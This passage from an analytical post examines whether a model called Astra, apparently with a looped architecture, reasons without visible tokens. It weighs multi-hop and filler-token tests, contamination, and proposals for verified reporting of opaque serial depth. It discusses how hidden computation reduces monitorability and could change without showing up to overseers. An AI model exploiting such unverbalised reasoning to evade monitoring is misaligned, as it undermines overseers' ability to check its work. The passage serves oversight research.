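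The filler's effect complicates most of the budgets for defining knowledge. With or without the filler, Astra writes no reasoning and produces its first answer token at the end of one pass over the prompt. A researcher who counted written tokens, passes or serial steps would record nearly the same budget in both cases, although Astra answers 12 more questions out of every 100 correctly with the filler. The budget therefore also has to include the prompt's length. If Astra has a halting rule, the filler might also change how many loops it runs, and nobody outside OpenAI could see that.

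### Looping, a better model, or familiar questions

The multi-hop results are what one might expect from looping, because each new loop gives the model another chance to look up a fact in its early layers, using the whole hidden state from the previous loop. The test's author favours this explanation, and it agrees with the experiments of Kohli and colleagues, in which a four-layer model run twice could combine facts that an eight-layer model run once could not. Those experiments also weaken the argument, reported in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, since two models of equal depth may differ in how many facts they can combine without showing the steps.

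The size of the jump is harder to attribute to looping. In Thinking Machines' variable-loop model, going from one loop to three raised the time horizon 2.3-fold, while the increase from GPT-5.5 to Astra is about sixfold if the 19-minute figure is right. The comparison is rough because looping might help a much larger model more.

Pachocki's figure is little help for judging how Astra's depth differs from that of its immediate predecessors, because it compares Astra with GPT-4. "Within a factor of two" means between half and twice GPT-4's depth. If GPT-5.6 Sol also falls in that range, Astra could be anywhere from a quarter as deep as Sol to four times as deep.

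OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the system card attributes mostly to shorter and less informative written reasoning. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the decline to more intelligent models rather than "architecture changes". Pachocki likewise writes that with better pretraining, models become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

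The researcher who devised the multi-hop test replies that "more intelligent" explains nothing unless some mechanism lets the model do more steps in a pass. That is a fair objection, but such a mechanism could work without loops. Biran and colleagues found that ordinary models tended to succeed at two-part questions when they completed the first lookup in an earlier layer. Training that made every lookup finish earlier would leave more layers for further lookups, with no change to the architecture. Nobody has shown that this happened in Astra.

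Contamination is also possible, meaning that Astra may have seen the test questions or their answers during training. The multi-hop test's author suspected this when the first horizon estimates appeared, but became much less suspicious after Astra answered newly written questions. Those answers don't show whether Astra was trained on the older benchmarks, several of which are public.

The filler result is some evidence against contamination in maths, because a model that had memorized an answer shouldn't need 500 numbers to produce it. But this applies only to the problems Astra missed without the filler and solved with it. Astra could still have memorized some of the 77% it got right immediately.

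These explanations don't exclude one another, and outside testing can't measure how much each contributes. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in training data and methods, and perhaps in architecture. Isolating the effect of looping would require running the same weights at several loop counts on the same questions, as Thinking Machines did, and only OpenAI can do that with Astra. If accuracy on the Einstein version rose with each loop while accuracy on single facts stayed flat, looping would be the likely cause.

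### What a questioner can claim

If Astra answers the Belgrade question with "boron" 20 times out of 20, it is fair to say that it knew the answer without written reasoning, at whatever loop count OpenAI was using that day. Testing rewordings as well would strengthen the claim. The tester doesn't need to know the loop count, because the model has already done enough computation to answer.

Failures are much harder to interpret. A score of 20% on the Einstein version shows that Astra doesn't reliably know the answer in that configuration. It doesn't show that the weights lack anything needed to answer, or that the same model would fail with one more loop. An overseer therefore can't conclude from the failure that Astra could never work out something of similar difficulty without showing its reasoning. Even in the current configuration, a different prompt or some filler might be enough for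 it to succeed.

If the loop count is adjustable, a claim about what Astra knows also needs a date, because OpenAI could raise the count without changing the weights or the model's name. A questioner could repeat a fixed set of questions every month and watch for sudden changes. If the score on the Einstein version rose from 20% to 90%, the cause could be a change in the loop count, the weights or the instructions that OpenAI adds to prompts. A reasoning token count of zero in the interface wouldn't rule out a change in the loop count, because loops don't produce tokens.

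Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would fill part of this gap by having companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports of opaque serial depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. The evaluators could interview employees instead of seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements to them.

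As an alternative, Redwood Research suggests checking whether a model with a new design scores higher without written reasoning than its general ability would predict. This would be a useful test of OpenAI's explanation for Astra, because a better model with the same architecture should stay close to the historical relationship between general ability and scores without written reasoning.

If the model's depth were verified, a questioner could put an upper limit on the computation behind an answer but still wouldn't know how many loops the model ran, which might be far fewer than the maximum. The company would have to report the loop count with each reply, as it already does with reasoning token counts.
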